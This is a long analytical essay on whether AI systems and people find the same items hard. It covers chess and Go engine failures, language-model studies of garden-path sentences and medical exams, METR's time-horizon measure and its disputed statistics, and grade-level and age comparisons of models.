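Language models play chess much worse than engines, so their success rates vary enough across puzzles to compare with the human ratings. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* found significant correlations between those ratings and how often language models solved the puzzles. For logic puzzles such as mazes and sudoku, *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72 between difficulty for people and for three language models. The correlations between the models themselves were about the same, at 0.60 to 0.72.

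Researchers can also train a network to predict the human ratings directly, which tests how well the position and its solution predict a puzzle's difficulty for people. In *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024), the best network came within three rating deviations (a measure of the uncertainty in a puzzle's rating) of the true rating for 68% of puzzles. If that uncertainty were the only source of error, almost every prediction would have been that close, so the network missed much of what makes puzzles hard for people.

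An engine's ordinary score measures who is ahead, so it is a poor guide to how difficult a position is for people. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, points out that when two positions have the same score, one may lead to a series of forced moves while the other may demand nearly perfect play. Most players below expert level struggle when they have several plausible moves at each step, especially in positions the engine scores as nearly level. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) found that some positions engines score as equal consistently favor one side when people play them.

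### Rare positions and the limits of repair

The fortress and loop failures rarely occur in ordinary play. Chess players composed many of the Penrose positions specifically to trick computers, and loops are very uncommon in normal Go. Someone who uses Stockfish to review club games will seldom be affected by these failures. They matter more when an opponent can choose the position, as the adversary did when it led KataGo into a loop in game after game.

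More search helps, but the gains require far more computation. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times as many, cut the original adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%. At that setting, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Stockfish 15's score on the Penrose set rose from 42.3% to 56.6% when it had twenty minutes per position instead of two.

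The Go results prove that a solver can be far stronger than every human overall and still fail items that much weaker players get right, even if those failures are rare or later repaired. KataGo's loops are one well-documented exception, which is enough to refute the general rule but doesn't show how many others exist. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed their games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until they trained a program to look for one.

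## Do the orderings converge as models improve?

KataGo could still be beaten with loops after years of improvement, so a stronger program doesn't necessarily find the same things hard as people do. Language models could be different, because they learn from text that people wrote. In two 2025 studies of misleading sentences, stronger models had difficulty orderings closer to people's, but in two other studies from that year, one of medical questions and one of story analogies, stronger models matched people less well.

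### Misleading sentences

In a garden-path sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", people tend to assume that the man hunted the deer, until the sentence stops making sense. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 language models on four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures, including nested clauses such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". People saw each sentence one word at a time, had five seconds to answer a question about it, and were right only 28% of the time. Most of the models, which received the whole sentence at once, did better.

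The researchers ranked the seven structures by average accuracy, for people and for each model. Larger open models generally had higher rank correlations with people, and OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest, 0.93. Swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of seven gives that correlation. A standard approximation puts its 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.57 to 0.99. Because it is the best of 31 results, it also overstates what a typical model achieves. People's order might change slightly if the test were repeated, since they scored 28%, 30% and 32% on three of the structures.

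The correlation may also stop rising among the strongest models. With little or no reasoning, OpenAI's three most accurate models were o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, whose average scores give correlations of 0.75, 0.78 and 0.69. GPT-5 got 47% on garden-path sentences and 94% on the other structures, while people got 26% and 32%.

*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) gives better evidence of convergence because it compares individual sentences. The researchers varied one kind of garden-path sentence in several ways, such as replacing the deer with a child, which people are unlikely to think the man hunted. Ten people answered each of the 456 combinations of sentence and question. Across individual sentences, rank agreement with people rose with model size in every model family. It also rose across intermediate versions of OLMo-7B saved during training,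 so differences between model families can't explain that increase. Across the averages for the six sentence types, all the models agreed well with people, and size made little difference.

Part of this agreement may come from the answer key. The key counts "yes" as a wrong answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?", although the researchers accept that the strict answer is "not necessarily". People made more mistakes when the wrong reading was plausible, and plausibility mattered more than grammar. A stronger model could therefore match people better because it has learned what men usually hunt, without having the same trouble with grammar.

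### Two studies in which stronger models matched people less well

In *The answer may vary*, Buhl (2025) gave 60 multiple-choice questions on anaesthesiology to clinical fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, and put each question 100 times to each of five language models. The fellows averaged 57%, and the models averaged between 58% and 85%. Three models' success rates on individual questions correlated weakly with the fellows', at 0.28 to 0.29. The two highest-scoring models showed no correlation. Buhl suggests that models' results may become worse predictors of human performance as models become more powerful.

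With 60 questions, however, the 95% confidence interval around 0.28 runs from about 0.03 to 0.50, and the interval around zero runs from about −0.25 to 0.25, so all five models could have the same true correlation of, say, 0.15.

The story-analogy study is smaller still. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) used 18 problems that ask which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third. GPT-4o-mini got 70% of them right and had a correlation of 0.53 with people's accuracy on each problem. Llama 3.1 70B was the most accurate model, at 85%, but had the lowest correlations. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than GPT-4o-mini, at 65%, and its correlation with people was not statistically significant. The researchers call GPT-4o-mini the smallest model, but OpenAI has not published its size.

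The researchers tested four models with two prompts each, and only one of the eight correlations was significant. Even if no model's results were actually related to people's results, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

One of the prompts, which added model-written hints, raised the accuracy of all four models but lowered the correlation for three. Inani and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which scores come so close to the maximum that differences between items disappear. A ceiling effect can't explain much of the drop for GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy only rose from 70% to 74%.

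### Ceiling and floor effects

A ceiling effect is a form of restricted range, and it can make a correlation very small even when two orderings agree perfectly. A model that scores 98% on 500 items makes ten errors. If it misses the ten items that people find hardest, rho is still only 0.24, because the other 490 items all tie. If two of the ten errors are on the items people find easiest, perhaps because the answer key is wrong, rho falls to 0.15. The same limit applies when a model solves only ten of the 500 items, and is then called a floor effect.

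Under the one-parameter IRT model, the correlation can rise and then fall as AI systems improve. In a hypothetical example, a large set of items has difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 2. The difficulties are the same for people and for five AI systems of increasing ability, and each system tries each item once.

| Model's ability | Accuracy | Expected rank correlation with people's ordering |
|---|---|---|
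| −4 | 3% | 0.16 |
| −2 | 17% | 0.36 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.16 |

The same items are hard for all five models. As the models improve, they become more like people across the three weakest and less like people across the three strongest, so testing only the weakest three or only the strongest three would lead to opposite conclusions.

Real studies run into both limits. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six kinds of task. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every mathematics item in the comparison, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation for them. On mental rotation, which involves recognising a turned shape, all the models scored close to chance. Where the researchers could compare individual items, most correlations were small but positive, and slightly higher for larger models.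 Agreement about which of the six tasks were hard rose more clearly with model size.

### The sweet-spot hypothesis

Amouyal and colleagues studied seven sentence structures and propose that models resemble people most when the models are neither too weak nor too strong. For each difficult sentence, they wrote an easier version, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". People do better on the easier version. A model in this "sweet spot" does too, while a weaker one fails on both versions and a stronger one gets both right.

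To test this, they looked for models that lacked the human pattern even though both a smaller and a larger model in the same family showed it. For six of the seven structures, they found at most two such exceptions among 28 models. But the hypothesis is partly true by definition, since a model that solves everything can't do better on one version than on the other. The hypothesis also concerns only which version of a sentence is harder, so a model could match people on this for all seven structures and still rank the structures differently from people.

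The exception was the structure in the deer example. The largest Llama model did no better on the easier versions than on the difficult ones. High accuracy can hardly be the reason, since it got only 25% of the difficult versions right. People did only slightly better on the easier versions, at 19% against 13%.

Models of moderate ability can help predict how students will do. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to play students of varying ability and used their answers to estimate the difficulty of school mathematics questions. The estimates correlated with real students' results at up to 0.82, and Gemma models, which were worse at mathematics, gave better predictions than Llama and Qwen models. But in the Spelling Bee puzzles that Tuck and Verma used, the two proprietary models found the most words and also matched people best.

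### Disagreement that a ceiling can't explain

García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether a ceiling alone could explain a moderate correlation. They gave 828 questions from four Spanish exams for health professionals to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, in 12 configurations. All 12 got 81% of the questions right, and the rank correlation with candidates' success rates was 0.40. The researchers then simulated models that were uniformly better than the candidates but had the same order of question difficulty. Even with the ceiling, the simulated correlation was 0.63.

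There were also 147 questions that most candidates missed and every configuration solved, compared with 51 in the simulation. This is good evidence that the models are especially strong on some questions people find hard. But the difference may be smaller than it looks. The 12 configurations were six setups with two prompts each, so they probably shared many mistakes. If the simulation treated their mistakes as independent, it would have predicted too high a correlation.

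The remaining mistakes still followed human difficulty to a large extent. Accuracy was 72% on the tenth of questions that candidates found hardest and 100% on the easiest tenth. Two other medical studies found similar declines across five levels of difficulty:

- In *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures*, GPT-5 Instant's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 78.1% on a German exam, with levels based on data from users of a study platform.
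- In *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, o3 fell from about 98% to 86%. GPT-4, an older model, was at least 20 percentage points worse at every level.

Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, emphasise disagreement instead. On one exam of 3,227 questions, 128 text questions were hard for students, meaning that at most 30% got them right. At least two top models missed each of 93 text questions. Only 12 questions were in both groups, but chance alone would give an overlap of about four. On a second exam, the overlap was 40, compared with about 20 by chance. Students and models therefore share some difficulties, though most of the questions that top models miss are not among the hardest for students.

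### Ways around the ceiling

Strong models fail again on harder items of the same kind, but people must still be able to solve some of these items, or human scores will be near zero. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) kept only the 56 ARC puzzles on which people and every model configuration had made at least one error. Stronger models' mistakes were harder to tell apart from people's than weaker models' mistakes were. This is some evidence of convergence in the kinds of mistakes models make, but those can become more human-like even if the order of difficulty doesn't.

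Repeated attempts help when a model's answers vary. In the IRT example, the strongest model has a 99.8% chance of solving the easiest item and an 88% chance on the hardest. With 100 attempts per item instead of one, the expected Pearson correlation would rise from 0.16 to about 0.8. But repeating a question adds little when a model answers consistently, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 did in Buhl's study.

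Limiting a model's reasoning also brings back errors, but it can change which items are hard. In the study of seven structures, more reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 55 percentage points on sentences like the one about the deer, but made no real difference on confusing negations such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored".

Researchers can also ask models to rate difficulty, which works even for questions that a model always answers correctly. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, found a correlation of 0.44 between Claude Opus 5's ratings and the difficulty of 201 US medical licensing questions for people. The models that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 averaged 0.13 on the full set of these questions. Models may therefore be getting better at judging what people find hard, but this doesn't show that they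 find the same questions hard themselves.

### One set of puzzles over several generations

The Dutch puzzles in *The Shared Word* can be used to compare OpenAI models released over about 20 months. The table compares results on the 43 puzzles that none of three people solved with results on the 57 that all three solved. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the last column gives the odds on the easier puzzles divided by the odds on the harder ones.

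| Model | None of the three people solved it | All three people solved it | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 31.8% | 78.1% | 46.3 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 31.4% | 78.9% | 47.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning (July 2026) | 46.5% | 87.4% | 40.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning (July 2026) | 72.5% | 95.3% | 22.8 | 7.7 |

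The ratio of odds hardly changes, although the gap in percentage points halves, which could be mistaken for divergence from people. The one-parameter IRT model predicts this pattern when a model's ability rises and the relative difficulty of the items stays the same. The ratios are imprecise, however. With maximum reasoning, Sol failed the equivalent of fewer than three of the 57 easier puzzles, so its true ratio could be from about 2 to 30.

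The ratio was lower, between 2.4 and 6.5, for the study's 21 open-weight models, which all scored below 40% overall. GPT-4o scored 56%, about the same as people. On these puzzles, models seem to have moved closer to people's ordering until they were about as accurate as people, then stayed about as close while their accuracy rose to 89%.

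## Can human working time measure how hard a task is for AI?

If tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, difficulty for people can be used to measure AI ability. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, devised by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours.

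METR assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. The studies of thinking time support a similar idea for short puzzles, but METR applies it to work that takes professionals up to 30 hours.

### How METR builds the scale

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The table shows a few of them.

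| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster |

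METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. For most of the others, the researchers paid professionals with about five years' experience and gave bonuses for speed. They took the geometric mean of only the successful attempts as the task's length, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. When no attempt succeeded, they estimated the length themselves. For a few machine-learning tasks, people instead spent about eight hours on each, and a model succeeded if it matched their average score.

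Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its results:

P(success) = logistic(slope × (log horizon − log task time))

The logistic function here comes from the one-parameter IRT model, with the log of the horizon in place of ability and the log of the human time in place of difficulty. METR therefore measures difficulty by people's working time instead of estimating it from the models' answers.

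Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is logistic(0.6 × 2), or 77%. A sixteen-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is 23%. The chance reaches 80% at 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, which puts the 80% horizon at about 48 minutes. If the slope were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be about 108 minutes.

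The same curve gives a 99% horizon of only 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take about 300 very varied tasks of each approximate length, with almost no faulty ones.

### Growth since 2019

In early 2025, the longest horizon was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot showed horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year.

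By then models were becoming too capable to measure with METR's tasks, none of which took people more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours on those tasks as unreliable.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on much longer tasks and on some that are harder to score. Newsroom America reported that METR's researchers judged none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on work with checkable answers may therefore not carry over to work that needs judgement.

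### How well human time predicts success

In the original data, the log of a task's human time and its average success rate across all the models had a correlation of magnitude 0.91, so human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success. Kwa and colleagues point out that this correlation is higher than the average correlation between two models, 0.73. But that comparison favours human time, because averaging over many models removes noise that remains when one model is compared with another.

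The wide range of task lengths also raises the correlation. The longest tasks took people tens of thousands of times as long as the shortest, and it is easy to predict that a model will do better at recognising a file name than at a day of programming. If the relationship were a straight line with even scatter, cutting the spread of log times to a third would lower the correlation from 0.91 to about 0.59.

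Human time barely predicts difficulty for AI among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a later version of the suite, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let difficulty for AI rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat over this range, so a half-hour task was hardly any harder for AI than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it was close to METR's straight line.

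Human time is also a weaker guide to a single model's result on a single task. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its 50% success rate at this length mostly reflects a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

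Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the suite. When an AI system tried a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If human time determined the chance of success and each attempt were independent, this would have happened in only about 60% of them.

### Tasks of equal length

METR's researchers accept that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models. After the researchers accounted for length, models still tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40. Models therefore share some difficulties that human working time doesn't measure.

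Human working time doesn't capture what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They checked the longer tasks for 16 features, such as unclear feedback, a novel situation or a need to coordinate in real time. Each extra feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. The tasks had 3.2 of these features on average and never more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Time horizons measured on METR's tasks therefore probably overstate how long a task AI can complete in much real research.

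They reply that messiness lowers success rates without slowing the trend. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. They also argue that an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than any one horizon. This is a good defence as long as new models improve on messy and tidy tasks at similar rates, but the data comparing the two end in early 2025.

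The time a task takes also depends on who does it, so it measures difficulty for a particular group of people. When METR timed repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Models' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the staff's, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

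### Guessed times for long tasks

Long tasks matter most for measuring the best models, but METR has the fewest measured human completion times for them, as Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, noted in a discussion of Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks then had measured times, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

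Barry examined the size of these errors in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). He calculated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are more likely to have been overestimated, so the errors probably make the best models' horizons too long. Barry's rough correction cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, but he couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

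Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, responds to this objection in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026). He argues that errors in human times barely affect the doubling time because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. He adds his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that if METR has consistently misjudged the long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

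A later reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), mostly supports Kwa. It carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make hard tasks look too short and could also change the doubling time.

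### The choice of curve

Barry also tried other curves, and most of them lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%. Some doubled the 80% horizons. In one test, he changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results.

METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope gentler. The curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the model's estimated time horizon. A strong model's horizon therefore depends partly on careless mistakes in tasks that take people seconds or minutes.

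A small number of tasks can matter just as much. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

These results are all within the published range of uncertainty, but that range is very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Barry thinks the largest uncertainties come from the choice of tasks and from human time itself, which he calls "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for models.

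### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss argued in February 2026 that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, a 98% chance on an easy one and a 25% chance on a hard one. If the three kinds are equally common, its chance on a random task is 68%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, so the model averages 80% only on shorter tasks. At 50% the two effects cancel, so the dispute doesn't affect 50% horizons.

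METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss's model gave 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for random tasks, which is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to give Claude a random task.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the second definition, because it fits the curve to results from easy and hard tasks together. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR measures success on tasks of average difficulty. Barry agreed that random tasks are the right standard, but his own statistical model with varying difficulty gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's model treats errors in METR's estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which would exaggerate the variation and shorten the horizons.

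That explanation is plausible, given how far off the estimates can be, and it makes the full factor of ten unlikely. But it was Barry's guess after a quick look at Moss's code. Two reasonable models of the same kind gave 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten, so these figures are too unreliable to use for deciding which tasks to delegate.

### Is every doubling the same amount of progress?

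Even with perfectly measured horizons, we wouldn't know how much more capable a model with twice the horizon is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. Going from 10°C to 11°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 21°C, but test scores don't work this way. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four, and going from six to eight may take far more skill than going from four to six.

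Item response theory doesn't solve this. In its one-parameter model, each extra unit of ability raises the log odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. But the units are equal only as measures of success on those questions, and nobody knows how they convert into ability at mathematics.

Lewis rejects treating hours of human working time as equal units of capability because he finds the implications absurd. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, this gain of 426 minutes would be a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

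Counting doublings gives a more believable picture. The upgrade was 1.3 doublings, compared with 12 to 15 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 if GPT-2's horizon was between half a second and three seconds. But progress no longer looks explosive on this scale. Lewis points out that each doubling corresponds to about 6 percentage points in a model's raw score on METR's tasks, so the same results form a fairly straight line when plotted as scores and an exponential curve when plotted as hours. He suggests that the curve may be exponential because people's working time grows rapidly as tasks get harder for them.

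Nguyen and Fithian's evidence suggests that doublings of an AI system's time horizon aren't equal steps. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. They therefore conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to expect a straight line beyond the task lengths already tested.

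Lewis's argument is a strong objection to reading METR's graph as showing that AI becomes twice as capable every few months, but it doesn't affect forecasts about hours. A prediction that models will have an even chance of completing month-long software tasks by a certain date can be right or wrong whatever the units of capability are. Such a forecast depends on whether future doublings take as long as past ones, and Kwa warns that month-long tasks may not resemble current ones. Most work of that length involves other people, while all the METR tasks he lists are self-contained.

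### Software and other kinds of work

METR says that its tasks are mostly software and that horizons differ across domains by orders of magnitude. Using the same method, its researchers found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

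In some domains, a time horizon may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and model success on questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of paid work. If models fail long and short tasks about equally often, a small change in their success rate can change the horizon greatly.

Even software has an exception that Kwa says he can't explain. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, and found no relationship between a job's price and the models' success. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes, though it is a less direct measure than timing the work.

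METR's tasks may also overstate how well models handle work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam derived the METR figures from the models' scores on a general capability index, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. The rest could come from the companies' messier tasks, stricter standards or faster workers.

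The time horizon is therefore much better for tracking progress on one kind of task than for comparing different kinds. The doubling time for METR's software tasks has changed little under most changes to the analysis, even though individual horizon estimates can be off by a factor of two or more. But tasks from different domains can take people the same time and differ in difficulty for AI. If a model has a two-hour horizon for software, a gap of 40 to 100 times means its horizon for visual computer tasks is only one to three minutes. Ranking tasks by human time would then make a ten-minute visual task look easier than a one-hour programming task, although the model is more likely to fail the visual one.

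## What grade-level, PhD-level and human-level claims say about a model

Besides working time, people use age and education to describe a model's ability. Researchers have compared models with six-year-olds, and executives have compared them with high school students and people with PhDs. Schools and psychologists have long used similar labels for people, and their experience shows that the labels easily mislead.

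### Grade equivalents and mental ages

A student's grade equivalent is the school grade and month in which the typical student gets the same score. Star Help, a support site for school tests, gives the example of a fifth grader with a grade equivalent of 7.6, meaning the student scored as well as a typical seventh grader after the sixth month of the school year. This student is well above average for fifth grade but can't necessarily do seventh-grade work. To keep people from assuming otherwise, the tests don't report grade equivalents more than three grades above a student's own.

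Two students with the same grade equivalent may not have taken the same test. In an example from SUNY Cortland, ninth graders in the third month of school average 50 points on the ninth-grade version of a test, so a ninth grader who gets 50 receives a grade equivalent of 9.3. A sixth grader who gets 50 on the sixth-grade version also receives a 9.3, although the ninth grader probably knows more.

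The units are also unequal. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* describes a vocabulary test on which a rise from 50 to 55 points adds 4 months to a child's age equivalent of 4 years, while a rise from 165 to 170 points adds 22 months to an age equivalent of 16 years and 4 months. Pearson, which publishes such tests, warns against averaging age and grade equivalents or using them to diagnose or place a child.

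In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone called the idea of mental age a failure, partly because people used two definitions that give different answers. A score's mental age can be either the age at which that score is average or the average age of the people who get it.

Suppose we test children whose ages average 8 years with a standard deviation of 2. Their scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and age and score have a correlation of 0.8. The average ten-year-old then scores 58, so a score of 58 is a mental age of 10 by the first definition. But the children who score 58 are about 9.3 years old on average, because more bright nine-year-olds than slow eleven-year-olds get that score.

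Neither definition works for adults. If 16-year-olds and 40-year-olds both average 100 points, a score of 100 corresponds to a mental age of both 16 and 40. Someone who scores well above 100 has no mental age by the first definition, because no age group averages that much. Thurstone recommended percentiles instead, such as "brighter than 70% of children the same age", which at least require the tester to choose a comparison group.

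### Measurement invariance

All these problems arise even when the test suits the person taking it. Giving the test to a model adds another assumption, which psychologists call measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if members with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal definition, which amounts to:

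P(answers | ability, group) = P(answers | ability)

*Methodological and Statistical Considerations for the National Children's Study* uses a weaker version of invariance, which requires only that people with equal ability have the same expected score. The differential item functioning that chatbots showed on chemistry questions is a failure of invariance on single items.

Here is an invented test on which a child and a model both get four items out of six.

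| Item | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Count the dogs in a crowded photograph | Right | Wrong |
| Follow a tangled line to its end | Right | Wrong |
| Add 7 and 5 | Right | Right |
| Answer a question about a short story | Right | Right |
| Spell "necessary" | Wrong | Right |
| Multiply 384 by 27 | Wrong | Right |

If seven-year-olds average four, a child and a model that both score four both get an age-equivalent of seven. Most children with that score can count the coins in another photograph, so the child probably can too. The model will probably fail, but we couldn't predict that from its score.

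Proving that the test lacks invariance takes evidence from many children and models, because even two children with the same total may pass different items. If 95% of children with a total of four can count the dogs but only 10% of models with that total can, the test isn't invariant, and a total of four supports different predictions for the two groups. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a paper on a children's intelligence test, explains that two groups of people may need separate norms when a test works differently for them. If models had separate norms, their scores would no longer correspond to a child's age.

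A model's average score on a personality questionnaire can match people's and still mean little. Many questionnaires include both statements such as "I am talkative" and reversed ones such as "I am quiet", so that agreeing with everything doesn't produce an extreme score. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 out of 5 to every item scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues report that people's averages on one such questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66 across traits. The model therefore looks like an ordinary person, although it gave the same answer to opposite statements.

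Human questionnaires can also be poor predictors of a model's behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and some correlations were negative. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which translating an item changed models' scores by 5 to 20%. These results concern attitudes and traits, for which a model only has to describe itself. Ability tests may transfer better, because an arithmetic item at least requires the model to do the arithmetic, but each test needs checking.

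### Models with a child's age

The best-known age comparisons concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside. Solvers have to predict that Sam will expect chocolate, even though they know the bag contains popcorn.

In March 2023, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 solved 90% of false-belief tasks, "at the level of seven-year-olds". After reviewers asked for changes, Kosinski revised the stories and added controls in which the character isn't mistaken, for example because Sam looks in the bag first. A model that always assumes the character is wrong fails these controls.

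*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) reports the later results. The same version of GPT-3.5 solved 60% of the revised tasks, and 20% when it also had to pass the controls. The 20% score is below the average for three-year-olds, so the model's "age" fell by more than four years. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, a score Kosinski describes as on par with six-year-olds.

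Even the figure of six years is hard to interpret. To pass one task, GPT-4 had to answer 16 questions correctly across eight versions of a story. The children's results come from 178 earlier studies, which typically used easier scoring. If GPT-4 had the same chance of answering each question correctly, independent of the others, it would need to get 98% of questions right to pass 75% of tasks. Under the same assumption and scoring, a child who got 90% of questions right would pass only 19% of tasks, so six looks too low. GPT-4 also solved 90% of the tasks about mislabeled containers but only 60% of those about objects moved while someone was away, so a different mix of tasks would have given it a different age.

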